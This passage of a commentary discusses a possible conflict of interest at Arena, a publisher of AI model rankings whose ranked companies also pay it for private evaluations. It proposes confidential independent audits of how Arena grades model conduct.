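Publishers of safety rankings make many such decisions, including which requests a model should refuse, what counts as help and which model does the grading. Arena has a financial interest in how developers receive its decisions. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* points out that the companies whose models Arena ranks in public also pay it for private evaluations. Arena announced a $200 million investment at a $3.1 billion valuation on the same day as the Alignment Index.

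None of this is evidence that anyone has paid for a higher ranking, and Arena would lose a lot if buyers stopped trusting its rankings. But outsiders need a way to check them. They can refit the vote-based ratings from the published records, but to check the rankings of conduct they would need the conversations and the grading instructions, and many of those conversations contain people's private work. Arena could let independent auditors grade a random sample in confidence and publish how often they disagreed with its own graders.
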